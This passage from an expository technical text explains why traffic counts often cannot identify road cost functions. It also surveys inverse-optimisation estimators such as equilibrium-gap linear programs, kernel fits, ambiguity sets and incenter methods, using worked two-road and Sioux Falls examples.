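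Different sets of tolls can also have the same effect on route choice. For networks built by joining smaller pieces end to end or side by side, Bhaskar and colleagues convert any set of tolls into a standard form with the same effect, and search only among tolls of that form.

The price of anarchy can't be identified from flows either. Multiplying all costs by k doesn't change it, but other cost functions that produce the same flows can give a different value. At a demand of 12, it is 1.029 for the true costs and 1.048 for the pair 3 + x₁ and 9 + 0.5x₂.

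### Links that always carry the same traffic

Suppose road 1 consists of a bridge followed by a street, and nobody can join or leave between them. Both links carry x₁, and only their total cost matters to drivers. That total is 10 + x₁ if the bridge costs 4 + 0.8x₁ and the street costs 6 + 0.2x₁, but also if the bridge costs 4 + 0.2x₁ and the street costs 6 + 0.8x₁. Adding any function of x₁ to the cost of the bridge and subtracting it from the cost of the street leaves the total unchanged, so we can't tell from traffic counts which of them is the bottleneck.

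If some drivers turn off between the bridge and the street, the two links carry different flows. When the number who turn off varies from day to day, the analyst can begin to separate the two slopes. The analyst still cannot determine the constants 4 and 6, because the turn-off is now a node with its own h.

The cost function of a link that every trip must use cannot be identified from equilibrium flows, even if demand varies. Suppose an approach road leads to the fork, so that all traffic crosses it before choosing between the two roads. Its cost is part of both routes and cancels when they are compared, whatever the demand. The flows beyond it are the same whether crossing it takes one minute or d² minutes. Bhaskar and colleagues mention the extreme case of a network with a single link.

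The argument extends to any link that, for each origin–destination pair, lies on all the routes or on none. The only bridge between two halves of a town is such a link, because every trip across the river uses it and no other trip does. It may well be the most congested link in the town, but any cost function for it would be consistent with the observed equilibrium flows.

### What the assumed form contributes

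Squaring both costs preserves every equilibrium of the two roads, although it changes the costs far more than a change of unit does. More generally, replacing every cost function c on parallel roads with φ(c), where φ is any strictly increasing function, leaves the equilibrium at every demand unchanged. Each route is a single link, so the equilibrium conditions consist entirely of comparisons such as c₁(x₁) ≤ c₂(x₂), which holds exactly when φ(c₁(x₁)) ≤ φ(c₂(x₂)).

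From a perfect record of counts at all demands, the analyst could learn only one relation, x₁ = 6 + x₂/2, which gives the pairs of flows at which the two roads have equal costs. Any increasing cost function c₁ for road 1, paired with c₂(x₂) = c₁(6 + x₂/2) for road 2, would fit all of these counts.

Assuming that the cost functions are straight lines removes nearly all of this freedom. If φ has to turn the line 10 + x₁ into another straight line, it must be φ(t) = kt + m with k positive, which changes only the unit and the common level. So an analyst who reports that road 1's cost rises linearly with its flow is reporting an assumption. The counts could have refuted it, as they did earlier when road 2 really cost 16 + x₂²/8, but they can't confirm it, because the squares of the two lines fit equally well.

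Networks whose routes combine several links are more informative than parallel roads, because costs add up along a route and most transformations don't preserve sums. For example, a route made of links costing 3 and 4 ties with a single link costing 7, but if every link's cost is squared, the totals become 25 and 49. Drivers who randomise have a similar effect even on parallel roads, because they compare expected costs, and two roads with the same expected cost can have different expected costs once every cost is squared.

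Equal constant costs, such as 7 on both roads, leave drivers indifferent and so fit any flows. In the formulas above, this is the case b₁ = 0. Such costs belong to the consistent set, but they aren't observationally equivalent to the true ones because they don't produce any particular flows. They even fit the observations (8, 4) and (10, 3), which no increasing cost functions can explain. On a larger network, constant costs of hⱼ − hᵢ on every link also fit any flows, provided that none of them is negative.

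Requiring costs to increase strictly rules out constant functions but still allows nearly constant ones. The functions 7 + 0.001x₁ and 7.006 + 0.0005x₂ are a rescaled and shifted version of the true costs, so they predict exactly the right flows. But at a demand of 12, the two costs differ by at most 0.012 however the traffic is split, so almost any flow is close to an equilibrium. An estimator that accepts small departures from equilibrium has to guard against such nearly constant costs.

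### Flows and roads outside the record

The three observations in the running example involve c₁ only at flows of 8, 10 and 12, and c₂ only at 4, 8 and 12. If costs rise with flow, c₁(9) must lie between c₁(8) and c₁(10), but above 12, c₁ only has to exceed c₁(12). The cost of road 1 above 12 could be 10 + x₁ + (x₁ − 12)³ instead of the straight line 10 + x₁, and the counts would be the same. At a flow of 20, the first formula gives 542 and the straight line gives 30.

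When a road is unused, as road 2 is at a demand of 5, the observed flows give only a lower limit on its cost when empty. They would be the same whether the road were slightly too slow to attract drivers, much too slow or closed.

Observing both light and heavy traffic does not guarantee that every important link will be used at some point. Bhaskar and colleagues construct a counterexample from Braess's network. In one instance of it, drivers travel from O to D through either U or V. The links O–U and V–D cost x² + x, the links O–V and U–D cost 13x, and a middle link from U to V costs 32. At a demand of 6, three units take each outer route. Reaching V then costs 13 × 3 = 39 by the direct link and 12 + 32 = 44 through U, so nobody takes the middle link. At a demand of 18, the direct link costs 117 and the way through U costs 122, so the middle link is empty again.

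Counts at these two demands show only that the middle link costs at least 27, so it could cost 30 or 40, or be closed. These possibilities would not all produce the same flows at a demand of 12, however. With six units on each outer route, reaching V costs 78 directly and 42 plus the cost of the middle link through U, so drivers use the middle link if it costs less than 36. At its true cost of 32, it carries about 0.3 units of traffic.

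Bhaskar and colleagues prove that, for any two levels of demand of at least 1, some choice of cost functions makes the middle link carry traffic only when demand lies between them. They use this to show that learning an equivalent set of cost functions can take exponentially many experiments. When the data don't determine the cost functions, one option is to keep a range of functions that fit, which Bertsimas and colleagues call an ambiguity set.

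### The two shape parameters of the BPR function

The BPR function is also ambiguous if the capacity c is unknown, because different pairs of α and c can give the same curve. The delay it adds, as a fraction of the free-flow time, is α(x/c)^β = (α/c^β)x^β, so changing α and c while keeping α/c^β fixed leaves the delay the same at every flow x. With β = 4, a capacity of 80 and α = 0.15 give the same curve as a capacity of 100 and α = 0.366. This is why Boyles and colleagues warn against combining the default α with true capacity.

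Even if the capacity is known, α and β can trade off against each other. Suppose the analyst knows the delay only at x/c = 0.8. The parameters (0.15, 4) and (0.1875, 5) both give a delay of 0.0614, because the extra factor of 0.8 cancels the larger α (0.1875 × 0.8 = 0.15). At x/c = 1.2 they give 0.31 and 0.47, which on a road with a free-flow time of ten minutes means trips of 13.1 and 14.7 minutes.

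Knowing the delay at any second flow is enough in principle to tell the two pairs apart, but in practice the second flow has to be well away from the first. Between x/c = 0.75 and x/c = 0.85, the two curves differ by at most three seconds on a ten-minute road.

Higher demand doesn't necessarily produce a second flow on the road. Suppose the road has a free-flow time of 10 minutes and a capacity of 10, and the alternative road always takes 10.614 minutes. Drivers fill the first road up to a flow of 8, and all further traffic takes the alternative. Demands of 10, 15 and 20 therefore give the flows (8, 2), (8, 7) and (8, 12) under both parameter pairs, (0.15, 4) and (0.1875, 5). At a demand of 15 or 20, a toll equivalent to 2.5 minutes on the alternative road would distinguish the pairs, because the flow on the first road would rise to 12.0 with (0.15, 4) but only to 11.1 with (0.1875, 5).

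Assuming that all roads share the same α and β leaves fewer unknowns, but the observed flows may still not determine them. In *Statistical inference of travelers' route choice preferences with system-level data*, Guarda and Qian (2022) give an example of two parallel roads with the same α, β and free-flow time. At Wardrop equilibrium, traffic divides between these roads in proportion to capacity at every level of demand, whatever α and β are, so the traffic counts contain no information about either parameter. Guarda and Qian criticize earlier studies that estimated the shape parameters together with drivers' preferences for paying little attention to identifiability, although those studies' results on artificial data looked good.

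Lee and colleagues measured how wrong the estimated parameters can be when the fit is good. They drew the true α and β of each link at random, computed the Sioux Falls equilibrium, and used the flows on the 58 links at or above capacity as noise-free counts. Their best calibrations reproduced those counts with an average error of 0.057%, but the estimates of α were wrong by 70.2% on average and those of β by 20.1%.

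The textbook defaults of 0.15 and 4 would have been closer to the true values than the calibrated ones were. Lee and colleagues drew the true values around those defaults, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5, so using the defaults for every link would have produced typical errors of about that size. The calibrated values had root-mean-square errors of 0.135 and 0.996, even though the method penalized departures from the defaults. The search started near 0.30 and 5, and apparently it found parameters that matched the counts before it had moved most of the way back to the defaults.

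Lee and colleagues attribute the poor recovery to having 152 unknown parameters but only 58 counts. Counting all 76 links would not have been enough, because known demand fixes the difference between the traffic entering and leaving each node, so only 53 of the 76 counts are independent. Even with perfect counts on every link, estimating 152 parameters requires at least three different demand patterns.

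Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Bertsimas and colleagues don't claim that their fitted model reflects reality, "merely that it has good predictive power". *Using Inverse Optimization to Learn Cost Functions in Generalized Nash Games* (2021) reports flow errors of about one in a million at most, and presents them as a sign that its method recovers "viable parameterizations". That description is reasonable, because errors this small show that the estimated costs lead to the same flows in the cases tested. But the results of Lee and colleagues show that matching flows need not imply much about the parameters themselves.

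### What restores identification

When there are too few equations, traffic counts taken at different demands can supply more. In the two-road example, a second demand gives a second equation, and a third lets the analyst test the assumption that the cost functions are straight lines. But the unit of cost and the common level must come from information other than the counts.

The demands must also be known. Boyles and colleagues warn against estimating them from the same link counts, because finding a demand pattern that matches is "too easy". The chosen pattern may fit very well and still respond quite differently from the true one when something changes. In the network with two successive pairs of roads, 12 drivers who make the whole journey produce the same counts as 12 who stop halfway and 12 others who start there.

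In the day-to-day model of Wu and colleagues, each driver's estimate of a route's cost moves part of the way towards the latest actual cost every day, and the size of this step is one of the unknowns. They prove that the model is identifiable if, on some day before the last two, the difference in cost between two routes is not what drivers believed at the start. This requires at least three days of data. Otherwise drivers have nothing to learn from those earlier days, and the one remaining change in their beliefs can't separate the size of the step from θ. In the basic model drivers begin by regarding all routes as equal, so two roads with equal costs every day, as in an exact Wardrop equilibrium, fail the condition.

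Free-flow times are often the easiest information to add. If the analyst knows that the empty roads take 10 and 16 minutes, the observations give 8b₁ − 4b₂ = 6 and 10b₁ − 8b₂ = 6, whose only solution is b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.5. The free-flow times fix the level, and the 6-minute difference between them fixes the unit. If both empty roads took 10 minutes, the right-hand sides would be zero, and any flows would determine only the ratio of the slopes.

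Many traffic models rely on this kind of information. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey of methods for inferring an optimisation problem from its solutions, describes a model with the same assumptions as that of Zhang and colleagues, in which a link costs t0·f(x/c) and only the shared curve f is unknown. *Data-Driven Estimation of Travel Latency Cost Functions via Inverse Optimization* (2017) uses a similar form for several classes of vehicle and requires f(0) = 1, which fixes the unit because doubling all costs would make f(0) equal to 2. The shared curve also rules out arbitrary node constants, because they would change the costs of different links by amounts that no single f could reproduce.

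If f can be any increasing curve, however, even these conditions may not be enough. For example, two parallel roads have equal capacity and free-flow times of 10 and 16. If the first driver takes road 2 when road 1 is at 0.8 of its capacity, then 10f(0.8) = 16, so f(0.8) = 1.6. If road 1 is at 1.2 when road 2 reaches 0.8, then 10f(1.2) = 16 × 1.6, so f(1.2) = 2.56. The analyst can find f at higher flows in the same way, but any increasing curve from 1 to 1.6 fits the observations between 0 and 0.8, as long as the stretch from 0.8 to 1.2 is adjusted to match. Roads with other free-flow times fix f at more points, but its shape between those points depends on the family of curves that the analyst assumes.

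A toll in known units also fixes the scale. With a charge of 1.5 minutes on road 1, equilibrium requires 11.5 + x₁ = 16 + 0.5(d − x₁), so x₁ = 3 + d/3, one unit less than before. A toll of τ moves τ/(b₁ + b₂) units of traffic off road 1, so the analyst can infer from the one-unit shift that b₁ + b₂ = 1.5. Together with the ratios from the counts, this gives b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0.5 and a₂ − a₁ = 6. If the true costs had been 5 + 3x₁ and 23 + 1.5x₂, the same toll would have moved a third of a unit. When the toll is in money, the estimated slopes are in money too, and converting them to minutes requires knowing how much drivers would pay to save a minute.

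Bhaskar and colleagues extend this to larger networks with one origin, one destination and straight-line costs. As long as every link carries traffic, the equilibrium flows are a linear function of the tolls. In the two-road example, each minute of toll on road 1 moves two-thirds of a unit of traffic to road 2. A small toll on each link in turn is enough to find all the coefficients.

No toll can identify a₁ itself, because 3 + x₁ and 9 + 0.5x₂ produce the same traffic as the true costs under every toll. The level common to both costs would affect traffic if high costs kept people at home, but the standard model keeps demand fixed. Wu and colleagues allow commuters to stay at home, but with a probability that doesn't depend on cost.

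Travel times determine the level of the costs as well. Two travel times on road 1, at flows of 8 and 10, are enough to recover its cost function, 10 + x₁. The two ratios from the counts then give b₂ = 0.5 and a₂ = 16 without timing road 2. One travel time would not have been enough. The costs 2 + 2x₁ and 14 + x₂ fit all three observations and give the true 18 minutes at (8, 4), but they give 22 minutes at (10, 8) instead of 20.

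Direct measurements can also determine the shape parameters. Manzo, Nielsen and Prato (2014), in *The Effects of Uncertainty in Speed-Flow Curve Parameters on a Large-Scale Model*, fitted both shape parameters at once to speeds and counts from three Danish motorway stations, obtaining α = 0.33 and β = 4.04. An earlier study of Danish roads gave ranges of 0.5 to 2 for α and 1.4 to 11 for β, so their α is below the earlier range.

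Manzo and colleagues measured congestion by the density of vehicles relative to 28 cars per kilometre per lane, the density at which flow is greatest. They did not use the ratio of flow to capacity, because the same traffic count can come from a half-empty road or a nearly stationary queue. Their α and β therefore describe a slightly different curve from the one in a standard traffic model, and using them in a BPR function of flow and capacity involves a further approximation.

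## Choosing costs that make the observed flows nearly an equilibrium

Traffic counts seldom satisfy the equilibrium conditions exactly, whichever cost functions the analyst tries. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore look for the cost functions under which the observed flows come as close as possible to an equilibrium. They call this the inverse variational inequality problem, because it starts from approximate solutions of a variational inequality and asks for the function f inside it. (Other authors use the name for a different task, choosing tolls or other controls so that the resulting equilibrium meets set targets, as in *Regularized Projection Algorithms for Monotone Inverse Variational Inequalities* (2026).)

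### The equilibrium gap

The method measures closeness by the equilibrium gap, which is the total travel cost at the observed flow minus what the total would be if all the traffic took the lowest-cost routes and link costs did not change. Suppose the counts at a demand of 12 are (9, 3) instead of (8, 4). With the true cost functions, road 1 costs 19 and road 2 costs 17.5. The total is 9 × 19 + 3 × 17.5 = 223.5, whereas 12 units at 17.5 each would total 210. The gap is therefore 13.5, or 1.5 for each of the nine units on road 1.

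The gap depends on both the amount of traffic on the higher-cost road and the difference in cost between the roads. The flow (7, 5) is also one unit away from equilibrium, and the two costs again differ by 1.5. But only the five units on road 2 face the higher cost, so the gap is 5 × 1.5 = 7.5.

In terms of the variational inequality, a flow x̂ has a gap of at most ε exactly when

f(x̂)ᵀ(x − x̂) ≥ −ε for every feasible flow x.

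Setting ε to zero gives back the condition for an exact equilibrium. Bertsimas and colleagues call x̂ an ε-approximate solution.

A flow with a small gap can still be far from the equilibrium flow if costs hardly respond to traffic. To rule this out, suppose that for some positive number γ, any two feasible flows x and z satisfy

(f(x) − f(z))ᵀ(x − z) ≥ γ‖x − z‖²,

where ‖x − z‖ is the straight-line distance between them. Mathematicians call such costs strongly monotone. Every flow with a gap of ε then lies within √(ε/γ) of the equilibrium. In the two-road example γ is 0.75, so a gap of 13.5 guarantees a distance of at most √18, which corresponds to three units of traffic on the wrong road. The true figure is one unit. For the nearly constant costs 7 + 0.001x₁ and 7.006 + 0.0005x₂, γ is a thousand times smaller, and the guarantee says nothing useful about a demand of 12.

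### From the gap to a linear program

Computed directly from its definition, the gap requires a comparison with every other feasible flow. The node labels from the earlier test for exact equilibrium make this unnecessary. Bertsimas and colleagues argue as follows:

1. A gap of at most ε means that the observed total cost, minus ε, is no more than the lowest cost of serving the demand at fixed link costs.
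2. Finding that lowest cost is a linear program. Its dual looks for node labels that satisfy the link inequalities of that test and make the sum of demand times destination label as large as possible.
3. The two programs have the same optimal value. So the gap is at most ε if and only if some labels satisfy all the link inequalities and the observed total cost exceeds the sum of demand times label by at most ε.

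For the flow (9, 3), the destination's label y can be at most 17.5, the lower of the two road costs. The last condition is 223.5 − 12y ≤ ε, so at y = 17.5, ε can be as small as 13.5. A lower label such as y = 17 also satisfies the link inequalities, but it requires ε to be at least 19.5. Minimising ε therefore raises the label to the cheapest route cost, without having to calculate shortest routes separately.

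To estimate costs, the analyst makes the parameters unknown too. There is one set of parameters for all observations, but each observation has its own labels and its own ε. If both roads have straight-line cost functions, the observation (9, 3) contributes

y ≤ a₁ + 9b₁,

y ≤ a₂ + 3b₂,

9a₁ + 81b₁ + 3a₂ + 9b₂ − 12y ≤ ε.

Every term is a number times an unknown, and, as in the exact test, this also holds for curved cost functions of the form θ₁φ₁(x) + θ₂φ₂(x) + …. The program is therefore linear if the objective is the sum of the gaps or the largest gap. If the unknown parameters enter in another way, as the exponent β does in the BPR function, the program is generally not convex, and a solver may get stuck at a poor solution.

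The observations (8, 4), (14, 8) and (24, 12) illustrate what the program does when no member of the family fits. They were generated with a cost of 16 + x₂²/8 on road 2, and no pair of straight-line cost functions makes all three equilibria. With b₁ = 1, the smallest possible sum of gaps is 16, which the program reaches at b₂ = 2 and a₂ = a₁. The two roads then cost the same on the first and third days. On the second day, road 2 costs 2 more than road 1 and carries 8 units of traffic, which gives the entire gap of 16.

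Minimising the largest gap instead gives b₂ = 2.1 and a₂ − a₁ = −1.6, with a gap of 9.6 on each of the three days. The data don't determine which objective to use, so the analyst has to choose. The analyst also needs a normalisation, here b₁ = 1, because otherwise setting all costs to zero would make the gap zero on every day.

Because the program never computes an equilibrium, it works even if the fitted costs allow several equilibria, and it handles unused roads without special treatment. Bertsimas and colleagues contrast this with econometric methods that assume every decision-maker is at an interior optimum, where a small change in either direction makes no difference. That assumption fails for a driver who avoids a high-cost road.

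### Estimating a curve without choosing a formula

Assuming a specific formula for the cost function limits what can be learned from the data. Bertsimas and colleagues also give a version that assumes only that the cost of each link is t0·g(x/c), where x is the link's flow and its free-flow time t0 and capacity c are known. This version estimates the curve g, which is common to all links. Many curves may fit equally well, so they choose the smoothest one that nearly fits.

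They define smoothness through a kernel, a function k(u, v) of two congestion levels. A link's congestion level is its flow divided by its capacity. Fixing u and varying v gives a curve, and the candidates for g are weighted sums of such curves. For traffic, they use the polynomial kernel (s + uv)^d, which makes the candidates polynomials of degree d or less. The constant s affects how much each power counts in the measure of smoothness.

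That measure is called the norm, and a small norm means a smooth curve. If g is the sum of curves k(uᵢ, ·) with weights αᵢ, its squared norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(uᵢ, uⱼ) over all pairs i and j. With s = 1 and d = 4, the squared norm of the polynomial w₀ + w₁u + w₂u² + w₃u³ + w₄u⁴ works out as

w₀² + w₁²/4 + w₂²/6 + w₃²/4 + w₄².

Suppose the data fix g at two points, g(0) = 1 and g(1) = 1.15. The BPR curve 1 + 0.15u⁴ passes through both and has a squared norm of 1.0225. The curve with the smallest norm is 0.99 + 0.01(1 + u)⁴, whose squared norm is 1.0015. At half of capacity the two are close, with the BPR curve at 1.009 and the smallest-norm curve at 1.041. At twice capacity the BPR curve gives 3.4 and the smallest-norm curve gives 1.8. If the BPR curve were the true one, an analyst who relied on the smallest-norm curve beyond the data would badly underestimate congestion.

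The smoothest curve in this example is a weighted sum of k(0, ·) = 1 and k(1, ·) = (1 + u)⁴, the kernel curves at the two observed levels. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the same holds in general, so a search over infinitely many functions reduces to a search for finitely many weights. Any candidate g splits into a weighted sum of kernel curves at the observed levels and a remainder orthogonal to all of them under the kernel's inner product. A function's value at u is its inner product with k(u, ·), so the remainder is zero at every observed level. A nonzero remainder would increase the norm without helping to satisfy any constraint, so the smoothest fit has no remainder.

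The program then minimises

αᵀKα + λ‖ε‖,

where α is the list of weights, K contains the kernel values for all pairs of observed levels, and λ determines how much a close fit matters relative to smoothness. This is a convex quadratic program. Its constraints include the inequalities for labels and gaps, and two more conditions on g:

- if one link has a lower congestion level than another, g can't be higher at the first level than at the second;
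- at the observed level of one arbitrarily chosen link, g equals 1.

The first condition makes g nondecreasing across the observed levels, but g could still decrease between them. The theorem covers only constraints on the values of g at finitely many points, so it does not cover a requirement that the slope be nonnegative everywhere. The second condition fixes the unit of cost, so a fitted curve may need rescaling before comparison with the BPR curve.

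The program can become large because Bertsimas and colleagues use a separate set of labels for every origin–destination pair. On the Sioux Falls network, 552 pairs and 76 links give about 42,000 label inequalities for each observation. But once the weights are fixed, a computer can quickly find the best labels by solving a separate shortest-route problem for each pair. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore break the program into blocks.

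An analyst who already has a curve in mind, such as the default BPR function, can write g as that curve plus a correction and penalise only the norm of the correction. The estimate then stays near the initial curve where the data are uninformative.

### What the guarantees promise

Bertsimas and colleagues prove that a fit with small gaps on the observed data will usually have small gaps on new data. They assume that all observations, old and new, are independent draws from the same probability distribution, but they don't need to know that distribution.

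Their first guarantee applies when the analyst minimises the largest gap and the program is convex. Choose a fraction p of new observations that may have a larger gap than any in the sample. For N observations and k parameters, the guarantee can fail with probability at most

Σ C(N, i) pⁱ(1 − p)^(N−i), for i from 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. Suppose an analyst of the two-road example sets b₁ = 1, estimates b₂ and a₂ − a₁, and accepts p = 0.2. With 40 mornings of data, the sum is about 0.008. The analyst can then be more than 99% confident that at least four-fifths of future mornings will have gaps no larger than the largest one so far. With 20 mornings, the confidence drops to 79%. Additional parameters weaken the guarantee because they add terms to the sum.

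A second guarantee also covers the kernel version. With high probability, the expected gap on a new observation exceeds the average gap in the sample by at most a constant divided by √N. If the fitted costs are also strongly monotone, a small gap on a new day implies a small error in the predicted flows, by the bound √(ε/γ).

These bounds can be quite loose. Bertsimas and colleagues tested the first bound on simulated prices set by two competing firms. The analyst assumed the wrong formula for demand and lacked some information that the firms had. At 90% confidence, the bound allowed up to 21% of new observations to exceed the largest gap in the sample, but only 2.5% did.

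The theorems don't guarantee that the gaps will be small. If drivers don't behave as the equilibrium model assumes, the fit will be about equally poor on the old and new data. The theorems also don't guarantee that the fitted costs are the true ones, because observationally equivalent costs can have equally small gaps. If a road is widened after the last count, the new flows don't come from the same distribution as the old ones, so the guarantees don't cover the forecasts for which planners most need cost functions.

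### The Sioux Falls experiment

Bertsimas and colleagues tested the kernel version on the Sioux Falls network. They took the BPR curve g(u) = 1 + 0.15u⁴ as the true curve and treated the free-flow times and capacities as known. For each of 40 samples, they randomly changed the usual demands by up to 10%, computed the equilibrium, and then randomly changed the resulting link flows by up to 10%. The estimator received the changed demands and flows.

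They used half of the samples to try polynomials of degree 3 to 6, choosing the kernel's constant by cross-validation (repeatedly fitting to part of the data and testing on the rest). All four curves lay very close to the true one. They chose degree 3, although a cubic can't exactly match the true curve, which has a fourth-power term. They then refitted the cubic to the other 20 samples, because the theorems don't apply when the same data are used for both tuning and the final fit.

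On 500 new samples, the average gap was 6.5% of the lowest possible travel cost, and the predicted flows differed from the observed ones by 5.5% on average. Much of this error probably comes from noise in the test data. If each observed flow is too high by a separate random amount between 0 and 10%, even a perfect forecast of the true flows differs from the observed ones by about 5.5%. If the test data has this noise, the fitted cubic predicted about as well as the true curve would have.

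Errors in the measured flows can produce a gap even when the drivers are in perfect equilibrium. Suppose the two-road flows at a demand of 12 are measured 5% too high, at (8.4, 4.2). The true costs at these flows are 18.4 and 18.1 per unit, for a total of 230.58, while serving the actual demand at the lower rate would cost 217.2. The gap is 13.38, or 6.2% of 217.2, and 10.86 of it is the cost of the 0.6 units of traffic added by the measurement error.

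The experiment also tested the second guarantee, which implied with 90% confidence that at least 90% of new samples would have gaps below 973,000. In the test, 90% of the new samples had gaps below 778,000. The cross-validation estimate of 624,000 was somewhat closer but too optimistic.

This is a favourable setting for the method. Every link was observed, the demands were correct, and all links really did share one curve, so only a few parameters had to be estimated from 1,520 link counts.

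### Ambiguity sets

An estimator returns one cost function even if many others fit almost as well. To show the range of alternatives, Bertsimas and colleagues compute an ambiguity set, which contains all functions in the chosen family whose gaps stay within a tolerance. They then find the highest and lowest values that any function in the set takes at each of several congestion levels. Each calculation is a linear program, and together the results form a band around the estimate.

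If the cost functions are straight lines with b₁ = 1, the three exact observations (8, 4), (10, 8) and (12, 12) have no gap only when b₂ = 0.5. If the three gaps can add up to as much as 8, which is only 0.7% of the total travel cost of 1,104, then b₂ can be anything from 0.375 to 0.6. The difference a₂ − a₁ is 7 when b₂ = 0.375 and 5.2 when b₂ = 0.6.

The choice of tolerance therefore matters. One option is the smallest total gap that the family can achieve, or a small multiple of it. Another is to use the theorems to determine which functions we can't statistically reject given the data. In their experiments, Bertsimas and colleagues used twice the standard deviation of the gaps, estimated by cross-validation. The resulting band for Sioux Falls was narrow, which they take as a reason to trust the curve's shape. But the band includes only smooth curves that all links share, with the given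 capacities and free-flow times, so it doesn't show what would happen if those assumptions were wrong.

Bertsimas and colleagues' example of two competing firms has a much wider band. Each firm sets the price that maximises its revenue, subject to a price cap. Below the cap, the best price is the one at which marginal revenue (the extra revenue from a slightly higher price) is zero. They simulated 250 pairs of equilibrium prices. When they assumed the correct formula for demand, their program recovered the true marginal revenue functions exactly and found no other solution with that formula.

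They then fitted the same prices with a Gaussian kernel, k(u, v) = e^(−s‖u − v‖²), which allows a much richer family of smooth functions. This fit also had no gap but produced a different function, and the ambiguity set contained a wide range of others that fitted all 250 observations exactly. Each firm's curves cross zero at the same price and diverge elsewhere. The data show where marginal revenue is zero but barely constrain its slope or its value at other prices, and more observations of the same kind wouldn't change this.

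An analyst who had assumed the formula would have found a perfect fit and a unique solution, and might have reported the slope. The ambiguity set shows that the slope came from the assumed formula.

The richer family also has a drawback. In the second pricing experiment, which had hidden information, the kernel estimate was not monotone and allowed several equilibria, so Bertsimas and colleagues couldn't say which one it predicted.

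### The incenter of the consistent set

If several parameter vectors have no gap, the linear program doesn't determine which one to choose. Cui and colleagues object that the method of Bertsimas and colleagues selects one "without following a guiding principle". This is fair for the version with a formula, but the kernel version uses smoothness as its principle. Cui and colleagues propose selecting the incenter, an idea from *Learning in Inverse Optimization* (Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2023).

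The incenter is the direction inside the cone of consistent vectors that is farthest in angle from the boundary. Each face of the cone comes from an observation, and a small error in the data tilts the face. The incenter is the most robust to these errors because it stays consistent under the largest tilt.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues compare the incenter with an earlier proposal, the circumcenter, which minimises the largest angle to any other consistent vector and so limits the error in the worst case. Computing that angle for even one candidate is NP-hard, whereas finding the incenter is a convex problem if the consistent set has an interior. Their program finds the shortest parameter vector that makes every alternative worse than the observed choice by a margin that grows with the distance between the two.

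In the example with individual drivers, the splits of 12, 18 and 24 drivers confined b₂ and Δ = a₂ − a₁ to a quadrilateral, which is the slice at b₁ = 1 through a cone of vectors (b₁, b₂, Δ). The incenter of this cone, scaled so that b₁ = 1, has b₂ ≈ 0.54 and Δ ≈ 5.69, fairly close to the true values of 0.5 and 6. It lies 0.43 degrees from the nearest faces, while the true vector lies only 0.26 degrees from its nearest face. The incenter, as the most robust choice, is thus a sensible compromise, but the true vector need not lie in the middle of the cone.

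The result also depends on the units. If the analyst counts cars in hundreds, the slopes become a hundred times larger while Δ stays the same, which changes all the angles. The incenter then moves to b₂ ≈ 0.50 and Δ ≈ 6.24, in the original units. This happens to bring b₂ closer to its true value here, but an analyst wouldn't know which units to prefer.

Fluid traffic poses a more serious problem. When both roads carry traffic, their costs must be equal, so the consistent set has no interior. No costs can make every alternative worse by a margin, because moving traffic between two equally costly roads neither raises nor lowers its cost. The convex program for the incenter then has no solution.

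Cui and colleagues replace the strict constraints with a loss function, mainly because continuous flows have infinitely many alternatives, but also because no parameters may fit the data exactly. For each observation, the loss is the maximum, over all feasible flows, of the cost saved by switching to that flow plus the margin. Without the margin, the loss would be the equilibrium gap.

The margin can pull the estimate away from equilibrium. At the observation (8, 4), let D be the cost of road 1 minus the cost of road 2, and let m be the margin per unit of traffic moved. Moving all eight units off road 1 gives 8(m + D), and moving all four off road 2 gives 4(m − D). The loss is the larger of the two. Equilibrium requires D = 0, where the loss is 8m, but the loss is lowest at D = −m/3, where road 1 is cheaper. Scaling up all the costs would make this difference small relative to them, but the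 method also penalises large parameters.

To minimise the loss, Cui and colleagues repeatedly find the worst alternative for each observation and adjust the parameters to reduce its score. Finding that alternative can be difficult because the margin makes the function being maximised convex, and a convex function can have many local maxima. For continuous choices, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring distance as the largest change in any single component. With linear costs, the search then splits into two linear programs per component, or 152 for a network of 76 links. A second version of Cui and colleagues' method uses semidefinite programming (a form of convex optimisation over matrices) to ensure that the estimated costs are monotone.

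The tests of both versions used the Sioux Falls network, with two unknown coefficients for each link. Random changes of up to 10% in the demands produced 1,000 exact equilibria, half for fitting and half for testing. Both versions came much closer to the true parameters and flows than a randomly chosen parameter vector did.

The only baseline in the traffic test was a random vector, which is a weak one, although the method of Bertsimas and colleagues had already worked on this network. The parameter errors also remained large. The chart of these errors starts at 0.5, which means an angle of 29 degrees between the estimate and the truth if the normalised vectors have length 1.

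The evidence from other games is better. In a pricing game with two firms, the version with monotone costs had an average parameter error of 0.663, against 0.979 for the best competing method. In a game where three firms choose how much to produce, the errors were 0.562 and 1.089. The competitors there included the method of Bertsimas and colleagues. But this version also used prior knowledge about the shape of the utilities, so the improvement isn't due to the incenter alone. The version without that knowledge still beat the competitors in both games, but by less.

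### Roads with a shared capacity limit

In all the models so far, traffic can exceed a road's capacity, but the delay grows. Suppose instead that road 1 can carry at most 7 units. At a demand of 12, the flow is (7, 5) and the costs are 17 and 18.5. The drivers on road 2 have no better option, because road 1 is full. An analyst who didn't know about the limit would calculate a gap of 7.5 and might conclude that drivers were making mistakes.

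Game theorists call this a generalised Nash game, because the other players' choices affect which actions a player can take as well as what those actions cost. *Using Inverse Optimization to Learn Cost Functions in Generalized Nash Games*, by Allen, Dickerson and Gabriel, extends inverse estimation to such games. Each player sends one unit of flow and can split it among routes, and all players share a limit on the total flow on each link.

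The method adds to each link a price that can be positive only when the link is full. In the two-road example, a price of 1.5 on road 1 makes the costs equal again. Because the analyst doesn't know this price, an observation with road 1 full gives only the inequality c₁(7) ≤ c₂(5) instead of an equation.

Allen and colleagues write down the conditions for each player's flow to be optimal, given these prices and the other players' flows, and minimise the sum of the absolute violations. This too is a linear program. They assume that every player faces the same price on a full link. Without that assumption, the game could have other equilibria, in which a full link is worth more to some players than to others.

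In one test, on a grid of 16 nodes and 48 links, ten players travelled together between each of the 240 possible origin–destination pairs. The estimated costs reproduced the flows almost perfectly, with a total error of about 0.000008. The estimates of how steeply costs rise with flow were fairly good, with a typical error of 0.36 per link for true values between 2 and 10. The estimates of free-flow costs had a typical error of 3.2 for true values in the same range, about as large as if they had been picked at random from that range. This would be expected if constants can move between links without changing any route choice.

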